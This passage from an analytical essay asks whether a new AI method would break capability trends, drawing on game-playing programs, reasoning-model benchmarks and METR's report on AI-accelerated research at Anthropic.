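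Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) and rejected the single S-curve. Performance instead rose in steps, staying flat for long periods and then improving sharply. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never did. In lighting, for example, arc discharge lamps overtook gas discharge lamps, which had been stagnant for many years. Gas discharge then improved substantially after almost 20 years and regained the lead. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a forecasting model on this pattern, called Step And Wait, as an alternative to rules that predict smooth progress, such as Moore's law.

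Sood and Tellis's finding that technologies improve in steps, with standstills between jumps, and AI Impacts' finding that jumps are uncommon can both be true, because AI Impacts doesn't count a jump that only makes up for earlier years of standstill, however sudden it seems to users. A trend can therefore be smooth over a century but very uneven over the few years in which people have to react.

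This makes long trends less reassuring. If a new kind of AI improves in steps, its performance today is a poor guide to its performance two years from now, and people may not notice it catching up with language models. Language models could also regain the lead from a new paradigm if someone found a better way to train them.

Long trends also look smooth partly because of selection. People remember Moore's law because it held for decades, and they have mostly forgotten the trends that didn't. A fair test would list the trends people were following at some past date and check how many survived the next change of method. AI Impacts started from suspected jumps and Kurzweil from a famous success, so neither is close to such a test.

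### Which past cases resemble a new AI paradigm

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a class of comparable cases, and it can vary greatly depending on the class chosen. At least five different base rates for a jump worth more than a century of progress can be drawn from the material above.

| Comparable cases | Frequency of a very large jump | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One year in the life of a trend | About 1 in 1,000 | Most years contain no change of method |
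| Technologies on Wikipedia's list | 12 in 50, or perhaps 4 in 50 on stricter standards | The judgements are one person's |
| Trends that people suspected of jumping | 12 in 38 | AI Impacts chose them for their jumps |
| Changes of method among those trends | 4 in 11 | Most of the jumps are in narrow measures |
| Measures of performance or value | 0 in 9 | The sample is very small |

The first class gives a chance of about 1% for the next ten years. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who expects language models to continue much as they are, but far too low for someone who assumes a new paradigm will arrive within the decade. The fourth class fits that assumption better, and the fifth fits the kind of measure that matters. Combining them takes judgement. The data are compatible with a chance of about one in ten that a new method would cause a very large jump in a broad measure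 of AI's usefulness, but also with a chance as low as one in fifty or as high as one in four.

Sempere started from roughly a 10% chance that a technology would ever have a large, robust discontinuity. He raised this to about 30% for AI, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity among language models, but he admitted he had no principled way to make the adjustment. AI Impacts was more sceptical. Its page on AGI says that no argument had persuaded its researchers that a large discontinuity was more likely than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". That base rate is out of date, because the page refers to the older count of about five jumps. AI Impacts also treats the question as open.

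The counts leave out rises from zero, which some people consider the most worrying possibility for AI. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some broader measure on which people had already made progress, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, so it should still show up in the statistics. This seems right for most products, but it is less convincing for an AI that doesn't sell its services before it becomes dangerous. AI Impacts also concedes that its researchers may not have looked properly at how unusual new technologies affect very broad measures.

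Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes it hard to compare slow and fast fields. Before 1945, a century of progress in explosives raised energy per kilogram by about 13%. Training compute, at its recent growth rate of 4.1 times a year, increases 17-fold in two years. A new learning method that advanced AI by only two or three years of progress would not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standards, yet it could change what AI systems can do far more than a century's advance changed explosives. That hundred-year jumps are rare is good evidence against the most extreme breaks from trend, but much weaker evidence that a new paradigm would leave people enough time to adapt.

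How sudden a change seems also depends on who is watching. One critic of Sempere's exercise asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous for the Aztecs. European shipbuilders had improved their ships over centuries, but the Aztecs had seen none of the earlier versions when the Spanish arrived. If a company developed a new kind of AI in secret, its own researchers might see steady progress while everyone else saw a jump. Christiano's argument assumes that weaker versions reach the market, and most of the technologies in these studies became public early enough for that. The atomic bomb was an exception, because the American government kept it secret until dropping it.

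## What earlier changes of method in AI did to the trends

Only two of AI Impacts' 38 trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, come from AI itself. Neither had a jump as large as ten years of progress at its earlier rate. Methods have also changed in other areas of AI, and these changes are more like a new AI paradigm than anything in the history of ships or explosives.

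Most of the evidence comes from games, where researchers measure strength in Elo points, a unit of progress that general ability lacks. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

### Chess

Until 2017 the strongest chess programs all worked much the same way. Stockfish, which won a leading computer championship in 2016, scored each position by adding up features that experts had defined, such as each side's remaining pieces and the safety of its king. It searched 70 million positions a second to find the most promising move.

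DeepMind's AlphaZero used a neural network in place of the hand-written formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it was trained. The network starts with random settings, and the program plays against itself. In each position, the program searches through possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly. Training then adjusts the network so that it better predicts the moves the search favoured and the final result of the game. A better network improves the next search, which produces better games for training the network.

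AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72, according to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017). That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list as 2,902 in 2006 and 3,558 in July 2020, a rise of about 47 points a year. AlphaZero's lead therefore equalled about two years of progress. Stockfish had won its title a year earlier, so AlphaZero was about one year ahead of the trend. The true lead may have been larger, because frequent draws between top chess programs compress the differences in their ratings.

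Hardware explains AlphaZero's four-hour training time better than it explains its lead over Stockfish. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips to generate the training games, far more than any hobbyist could have afforded. In the match itself, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, and the two kinds of hardware are hard to compare.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to ten years of earlier progress on the Swedish rating list of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years, and coincided with faster test computers as well as a better program. The list doesn't include AlphaZero, because DeepMind never released it. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, and Christiano said a year later that the list didn't yet reflect what such networks could do once refined.

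Chess also gives some evidence about what happens when a method needs much less computing power than people already have. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, which had no neural network, would be rated about 3,000 on an ordinary computer from 1997, the year IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. On a 1994 machine, it would have roughly equalled him. People therefore owned computers capable of world-class chess about ten years before anyone had written the software, yet progress stayed steady because programmers found the improvements one at a time.

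### Go

Go programs improved by roughly 200 Elo points a year for decades. By 2012 the best played as well as strong amateurs, choosing moves by simulating many games with the help of hand-written rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks trained first to imitate expert moves and then by reinforcement learning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., January 2016) reported that AlphaGo had won 99.8% of its games against other programs. It had also beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, which people had thought was at least a decade away.

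DeepMind built three stronger versions over the next two years. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the ratings of all four versions. The rating for Crazy Stone, an earlier program, comes from a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). The last column applies AI Impacts' method, assuming a trend of 200 points a year and treating Crazy Stone as the best program of 2012.

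| Program | Date | Elo rating | Hardware during play | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2012 | About 1,900 | Not given | |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | 2.5 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | 1 |

Each step was a jump of less than ten years, but together they put Go about 11 years ahead of its trend. So whether AlphaGo counts as a substantial discontinuity depends on whether we treat it as one event or four.

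Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued about these figures in September 2021. Christiano first measured the gain in stones, the traditional handicap in Go, and put AlphaGo Zero five or six years ahead of the old trend. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the unit afterwards to make progress look predictable, and he considered going from a good amateur to the top professional level in four years a huge leap. Christiano answered that his graph of the old trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But when he recalculated in Elo points he got 11 years, and he settled on about ten. He attributed at least two of the 11 to faster hardware during play, and noted that games between programs tend to exaggerate large gaps in rating.

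Hardware mattered most in the first step. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in its match the following October. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) found that doubling the amount of search in a later program of the same type added about 200 points, or a year of progress on the old trend. But the later versions of AlphaGo used much less hardware during play than the first, so their gains must have come from better networks and more training.

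Silver and Schrittwieser's team tested the design of the networks separately. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with the newer residual network added over 600 points, and merging AlphaGo Lee's two networks into one added about 600 more. Together they could account for the whole step from Lee to Master. Residual networks came from image recognition, a much larger field, so part of the jump in Go came from an improvement that many other people had already worked on.

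The step to AlphaGo Zero, which became famous for learning without human games, was the smallest of the four. Master used nearly the same algorithm and network, but it had hand-written features and began by learning from human games. It was only 327 points weaker. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of Zero's design only to predict experts' moves. It played better than Zero at first, but Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. Imitation produced a useful system sooner, as it does with language models, but reinforcement learning eventually produced a stronger one.

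### From 2400 to 4000 in 25 hours

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how quickly extra computing power could move an AI through the upper part of the range of human ability.

1. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about 2400 Elo at hour 15, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4000 at hour 40, somewhat better than the best human.
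2. If the computers worked at a constant rate, 40 hours used 2.7 times as much compute as 15 hours.
3. Greenblatt measures the gain in standard deviations, which show how far a player is from the average. In a field of 100,000 players whose abilities follow a bell curve, the thousandth-best is about 2.3 standard deviations above average and the best about 4.3. He puts the gain at 1.9.
4. Tenfold growth in compute is about 2.3 times as large as 2.7-fold growth on a logarithmic scale. It should therefore give a little over four standard deviations, which Greenblatt rounds to four.

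The original paper shows the learning curve only as a chart, and Greenblatt read his two ratings off it by eye. They can be checked against one point in the paper's text, where AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, after 36 hours. A straight line between Greenblatt's two readings gives 3,744 at 36 hours. The match is this close partly by luck, because DeepMind allowed 0.4 seconds a move for the curve and 5 seconds for the final ratings, but it suggests his readings are about right.

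Greenblatt thinks the result exaggerates how fast AI systems improve. Developers choose a network's size and training schedule for the end of the run, so a system partway through isn't the best they could have built with that much compute. DeepMind's larger 40-day version seemingly needed more compute to reach both ratings. He believes the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating people, moved through the human range substantially more slowly. He also suspects that without search during play, the gain would be closer to one standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute. Search matters a great deal to these programs, and AlphaGo Zero's network is rated only 3,055 without it. For AI in general, he estimates about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

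These figures give very different times if each new system gets only as much extra compute as developers can afford. At the recent growth rate of 4.1 times a year, the 2.7-fold increase takes about eight months instead of 25 hours. On Greenblatt's general estimate, the same gain in skill requires a 38-fold increase in compute, which takes about two and a half years at that rate.

The record of finished Go programs fits his caution. Of the programs DeepMind compared, AlphaGo Fan was the first rated above 2400, in October 2015, and AlphaGo Master was the first above 4000, in January 2017. That rise took about 15 months from one system to the other, compared with 25 hours within a single training run. DeepMind didn't announce the match against Fan Hui until late January 2016, so Lee Sedol had only about six weeks to study the games before he faced a version nearly 600 points stronger.

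Training time depends mostly on the number of chips. AlphaZero, running on 5,000 TPUs, surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours according to the 2017 paper, and after 30 hours according to DeepMind (2018).

Going from beginner to champion took far longer. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to above the best human. AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in both Go (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*) and draughts (AI Impacts 2020), and about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft (AI Impacts 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*).

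These long crossings are compatible with the 15 months in Go because, for most of the 30 years, Go programs improved slowly below professional level with older methods, and AlphaGo then covered the top of the range quickly. If general AI followed the same pattern, people would have decades of experience with mediocre systems and about a year with systems close to the best humans.

### Image recognition and translation

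In the ImageNet competition, programs had five guesses at what was in a photograph, and an answer counted as wrong if none of the five was right. The winning programs in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features and had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network from the University of Toronto, reached 15.3%, while the runner-up was at about 26%.

The earlier winners had cut the error rate by 2.4 percentage points in a year, and AlexNet cut it by 10.5. That put AlexNet about three and a half years ahead of a straight-line trend, about five years ahead on a logarithmic scale, and about seven years ahead if one plots the inverse of the error rate. AI Impacts used the same three scales and also found no jump of more than ten years. But the earlier trend consists of only two competitions, so a slightly different result in 2010 would change these figures a lot.

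AlexNet's makers trained it on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week, so heavy spending doesn't explain the result, though they did benefit from cheap graphics processors and ImageNet's more than a million labelled photographs. Progress also sped up. The winning error rate fell by about 9% between 2010 and 2011, then by almost 40% a year to reach 3.6% in 2015. AI Impacts estimates that programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one.

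In translation, neural networks started out worse than the older method of piecing together translated phrases. Researchers score translations from 0 to 100 by how much they overlap with human ones. On a standard English-to-German test, a leading phrase-based system scored about 21 in 2014, while early neural systems scored about 17. Google's neural system reached about 26 in 2016, and the transformer reached 28.4 in 2017. The transformer's gain of about two points in less than a year was no faster than the progress of the previous two years. The transformer also needed less computing power than its best rivals, so extra hardware doesn't explain its gain.

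Users of Google's translation service saw a more sudden change than researchers, who had watched the neural method catch up with the phrase-based one and pass it over about two years. Google kept the phrase-based system until the neural one was clearly better, and reported that the switch cut errors by about 60% when people compared translations of simple sentences.

### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that EfficientZero, a new Atari program, seemed to be "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of current AI. EfficientZero could reportedly learn Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which needed 20 billion frames, or 200 million in a version that reused old ones. Yudkowsky thought this was the kind of research most relevant to AGI.

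EfficientZero's average score was about 2.7 times the previous best. Yudkowsky considered ratios of scores meaningless and asked instead how many frames the previous best program would need to reach the same score. Gwern guessed about four times as many, comparing EfficientZero with the version of MuZero that reused old frames.

Christiano replied that fourfold progress in a year wasn't surprising on this test. He guessed that the best methods had become four times more efficient in one earlier year and twice as efficient in the next. At that average pace, a fourfold gain would take about 16 months. It had taken a year, so EfficientZero was only about four months ahead of trend. Christiano suspected that the true gain was larger than fourfold, but even a tenfold gain would put it just over a year ahead.

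Christiano added that the record for learning from so little play had belonged to SPR, not MuZero. SPR came from a small academic group and was better than MuZero at predicting what would happen next in a game. EfficientZero combined that kind of prediction with MuZero's search, and he thought that simply joining the two would have beaten the record comfortably. More computing power wasn't the main reason for the gain, although he expected the combination to use a lot of it.

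Yudkowsky accepted that the result might be consistent with Christiano's view if few people had worked on the problem. But he said that few people could also be working on the research that leads to AGI, which might also start from a prototype mostly ignored for two years. Beth Barnes, another researcher in the discussion, gave him some support. One of EfficientZero's main additions was to check the program's predictions of the next frame against the actual frame, which provides hundreds of numbers to learn from instead of a single reward. Barnes said that people had been talking about this since about 2018, and she couldn't see why DeepMind hadn't tried it.

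Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also took part, suggested that DeepMind's failure to work on the problem should count against the idea that developers pursue whatever matters, since the company believed that learning efficiently from games was part of the path to AGI. Christiano thought there was about an even chance that DeepMind found this version of Atari uninteresting. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had made a serious effort, failed, and then been overtaken by a project of similar size.

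### Whether games are a fair guide to general AI

| Change of method | Lead over the earlier trend | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: AlphaZero, 2017 | 1 to 2 years | Sped up training; effect on the lead unclear |
| Go: AlphaGo versions, 2015–17 | About 10 years in total, at most 5 in one step | Explains at least 2 years |
| Images: AlexNet, 2012 | 3 to 7 years | Cheap graphics cards made it possible |
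| Translation: transformer, 2017 | None visible | Doesn't explain the gain |
| Atari: EfficientZero, 2021 | About 4 months to a year | Not the main cause |

These are famous successes, so a random sample of changes in method would probably show smaller jumps. Even among these, AI Impacts found no single step large enough to call substantial. Most of the new methods also had weak early versions. For example, well before AlphaGo Zero, the Go programs NeuroGo and RLGO learned by playing against themselves, but neither got beyond weak amateur level. Anyone who followed only the best Go program would have had little reason to notice them.

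In Go and image recognition, progress also became much faster. Between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero, Go programs gained about 1,000 points a year, five times the old rate. A forecaster who expected the old trend to continue through the change of method would have been badly wrong.

Christiano considers Go a poor guide to general AI because so few people had worked on it. He said that progress would be extremely fast if AI systems improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at games, but that such jumps become rarer as a technology attracts more money and effort. AlphaZero's results give this some support. DeepMind used the same algorithm and settings for chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero beat the champion shogi program, Elmo, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, a lead of about 400 rating points, compared with 100 in chess. One plausible reason is that programmers had put much more work into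 chess. The comparison is imperfect because frequent draws compress chess ratings and the two games differ in other ways.

The shogi result shows that a well-developed old method limits a new method's initial lead. Yudkowsky doubts that many people will be working on the new method, and the result doesn't show that they will.

Progress in games could be a misleading guide to progress elsewhere, in either direction. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, with exact rules and an undisputed winner, but most useful work can't be practiced this way. A new method might therefore progress more slowly outside games.

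However, Elo ratings don't measure AlphaZero's most important advance. Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind was aiming for simpler code that could do more things, not for the strongest possible chess program. Experts had spent decades refining programs that could play only chess, while AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go without expert knowledge of how to play them well. A graph of the human work needed to build a champion program for a new game would have shown a sharp break in 2017, even as chess ratings kept rising at nearly the old rate. For general AI, a change like that could matter more than a jump on any existing test. But AlphaZero could still play only games with known rules, so this break had little immediate effect on the rest of the economy.

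## What happened when reinforcement learning was added to language models

The change in how companies trained language models in 2024 is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether smooth progress survives a new method. Unlike Go programs, language models were already doing many kinds of paid work, and researchers have scores for models from before and after the change. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic released their own within six months, and by mid-2025 nearly every leading model was a reasoning model.

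### Training on answers that a program can check

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its method in detail when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It works roughly as follows.

1. Developers take a pretrained model and collect problems with answers that a program can check, such as sums with a numerical result or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with its working. The attempts differ because the model picks each word fragment partly at random.
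3. The program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody marks the working.
4. The training method compares each mark with the average for that problem. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation of the marks, 0.43, gives +1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one.
5. The method adjusts the network to make every fragment of the right attempts more likely and every fragment of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers.
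6. The adjusted model writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

If all eight attempts are wrong, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek's pretrained model could already solve 15.6% of the problems in a hard American school competition on the first try. At that success rate, a group of eight attempts contains at least one right answer about 74% of the time. At a success rate of one in a thousand, that figure would be less than 1%. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 71%, and that the model began to write longer workings without being told to.

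In pretraining, every token of text corrects the model, but in reinforcement learning the model may have to write ten thousand tokens to receive a single reward. This makes reinforcement learning an inefficient way to learn, but it rewards the model for being right rather than for resembling its sources.

### A small jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a break in four measures: the ECI, the 50% time horizon from METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems), a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

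The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. One option used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows for both a jump and a change of slope. Because almost any flexible curve can match past data, they fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and tested how well it predicted later ones. They then moved the date forward and repeated the test. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each date.

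Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line with no acceleration did best. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't trained models for. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could have gone undetected.

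Epoch AI repeated the comparison for the ECI in September 2026. Based on fitted lines, the record had risen by 14.2 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6.4 points a year with non-reasoning ones.

These figures allow a calculation in years of progress. In June 2024 the record was 130.0, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet held. In September o1-mini scored 136.6, and 6.6 points is about one year of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the twelve weeks that had passed leaves a jump of about ten months. Other reasonable choices give similar answers:

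| Comparison | Gain in points | Earlier rate per year | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini | 6.6 | 6.4 | 10 months |
| The same, with o1-mini at the bottom of its 90% range | 3.0 | 6.4 | 3 months |
| The same, with o1-mini at the top of its 90% range | 8.0 | 6.4 | 12 months |
| The same, using a trend that starts in December 2021 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7 months |
| Gap between the two fitted lines when o1-mini came out | 4.7 | 6.4 | 9 months |
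| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 12 months |

The last row is the cleanest comparison, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pretrained network and released it less than four weeks after V3. All six results are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

Scores on individual tests rose much more. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in the same school competition and the full version of o1 solved 74%. Mathematics scores leapt in late 2024, while the average of many tests showed about a year's progress arriving early. GPT-4.5, which was built by the old method and did not reason at length, passed the score of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, in February 2025, but by then the full o1 was five points further ahead.

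The steeper slope has mattered more than the initial jump. A forecaster who extended the old line in September 2024 would have predicted a score of about 144 for June 2026, but the reasoning line had reached 162 by then. Its lead over the old trend had grown from nine months to nearly three years.

Whether the jump counts as a discontinuity depends on a very short earlier trend. Epoch AI's non-reasoning line contains ten models and covers less than two years, during which progress was uneven. The record rose only from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024, and non-reasoning models then gained 11 points in the next twelve months. O1-mini would be about twenty years ahead of the trend at the first year's rate, enough for a substantial discontinuity, but only about four months ahead at the second year's rate, which includes some models released after o1-mini. GPT-4's score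 is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the flat first year may partly reflect measurement error.

Epoch AI published the method behind the ECI in 2025, when reasoning models already existed. The index is therefore weaker evidence than a measure both sides had agreed on in 2021 would have been, although some of its benchmarks are older.

### Whether progress sped up before o1

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before o1 appeared. It found that record ECI scores grew by 8.3 points a year from December 2021 until that date, and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. If the date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration.

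But the date isn't very certain. When the researchers redrew their sample many times, 90% of the estimates fell between March 2023 and August 2024. The same kind of analysis put the break in METR's time horizons in October 2024, when progress became about 40% faster.

The method also tends to date the break too early, because it requires the two lines to meet and so cannot represent a jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, the steeper line has to begin well before the jump to reach the new level on time. In the September figures, the reasoning line extended backwards meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. The method could therefore find a break in the spring even if everything changed in September.

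Part of the acceleration may nevertheless have come earlier, because the 11-point gain between February 2024 and February 2025 came from models that did not reason at length. Developers may have been using reinforcement learning on code and mathematics before they released models that write out long workings. They may also have improved their training data, or GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of its time that the following year looked unusually slow. Companies have published too little about their training in 2024 to show which of these happened.

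### METR's time horizons

METR's tasks are mostly in software, and its main figure is the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. These figures from Epoch AI's data use METR's original set of tasks:

| Model | Release | Time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | September 2024 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 30 |
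| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 39 |
| o3 (reasoning) | April 2025 | 91 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | November 2025 | 289 |

The arrival of reasoning models is hard to spot in the time horizons. o1-preview barely beat the previous record, and a model that didn't reason at length overtook it six weeks later. Horizons had doubled about every eight months from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they grew more slowly than that in the twelve weeks between Sonnet and o1-preview. They then grew much faster in 2025.

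The time-horizon estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than twenty. METR's research notes for March 2026 include one on how much its results depend on modelling choices. By April 2026 the best systems had reached about 17 hours, according to Globaia's AI progress tracker, *The Acceleration*, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Time horizons can therefore support the claim that progress sped up after 2024, with a doubling every 129 days since 2023, but they can't show whether it has sped up again since.

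### What else changed at the same time

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* points out that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began writing out their reasoning, and companies let them use much more computing power for each answer. Part of the gain therefore came from spending more on each answer. These explanations overlap, since DeepSeek's model learned through reinforcement learning to write longer reasoning because longer reasoning earned more reward. But thinking time can't grow indefinitely, because at some point the answers would cost more than they are worth.

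Increased training compute explains less of R1's gain. Based on the estimates that Epoch AI lists, turning V3 into R1 added only about 18% to V3's training compute. At the recent growth rate of 4.1 times a year, developers add that much in about six weeks, yet R1 gained a year's worth of progress.

Developers also concentrated on what the benchmarks measure. All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Even easily checked fields can improve unevenly. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models did better at programming, and worse at mathematics, than their overall scores would suggest. Passing a test also doesn't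 always mean the work is useful. A note listed by METR reports that many AI-written software changes passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests but were not good enough to merge into the actual project.

ARC-AGI-3 partly tests whether the gains extend further. The test, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a system into small interactive games without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them. On the foundation's standard set-up, the best score was 0.5% in the spring, 30% in late July with Claude Opus 5 and 63% in early September with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. (GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with extra software that OpenAI had designed to manage its context, so that figure isn't comparable.) A rise from 0.5% to 63% in six months is very fast on unfamiliar problems. But the games all have goals that a program can check. The scores also begin eighteen months after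 o1, so they can't show whether the new method broke an older trend.

Revenue is harder to target than a benchmark, and it was the measure Christiano liked in 2021. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Some of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, making up a larger share of the total each year. Revenue growth has risen each year since reasoning models arrived, with no sudden break in any single year.

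### AI systems that help with AI research

AI has also begun to speed up its own development, which could explain some of the steeper slope. METR spent eleven weeks investigating this inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR believes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

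The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores for its models, including unreleased ones, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Globaia puts the rates at about 15 points a year before and 29 after. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR roughly guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

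Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to tell by how much. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some of the findings.

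Estimates that start from the work of individual researchers vary even more. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys and concluded that a company report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Kwa (2026), a member of METR's staff, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result assumes that the extra code is as good as the earlier code.

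AI assistance is a poor explanation for the break in 2024, because the best model that summer could only do tasks that take a person about twenty minutes. METR found a second acceleration on top of the first, using a comparison period that begins in March 2024 and so already includes the first year of reasoning models. The thirteen months from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 are therefore the best period for judging reinforcement learning by itself. During those months, the ECI record rose at 12.8 points a year, twice the old rate.

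The second acceleration may be less widespread than it looks. When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. This could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, or that its rivals' earlier models were better tuned to the benchmarks. The estimate also depends heavily on a single model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points more on Anthropic's index than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. At the previous rate, that gain would have taken about six months. The rate rises 1.9-fold if the steeper line starts at the model before Opus 4.6, and 4.3-fold if it starts at Opus 4.6 itself. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, scored close to the old trend line.

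The public evidence doesn't yet show which interpretation is right. A straight line fits the ECI records well from September 2024 to June 2026. The record had reached 174 by November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. But this score is on a recalculated scale, which gives GPT-4 122 instead of 126, so it can't be added to that line without adjustment. Globaia notes that METR's findings fit both a one-time jump and a feedback loop in which each improvement speeds up the next.

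People still do the parts of research that depend most on judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing what to aim for. If AI also took over that work, progress could speed up without any new learning method, and it would become even harder to tell how much a new method had contributed.

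### Whether reinforcement learning scales predictably

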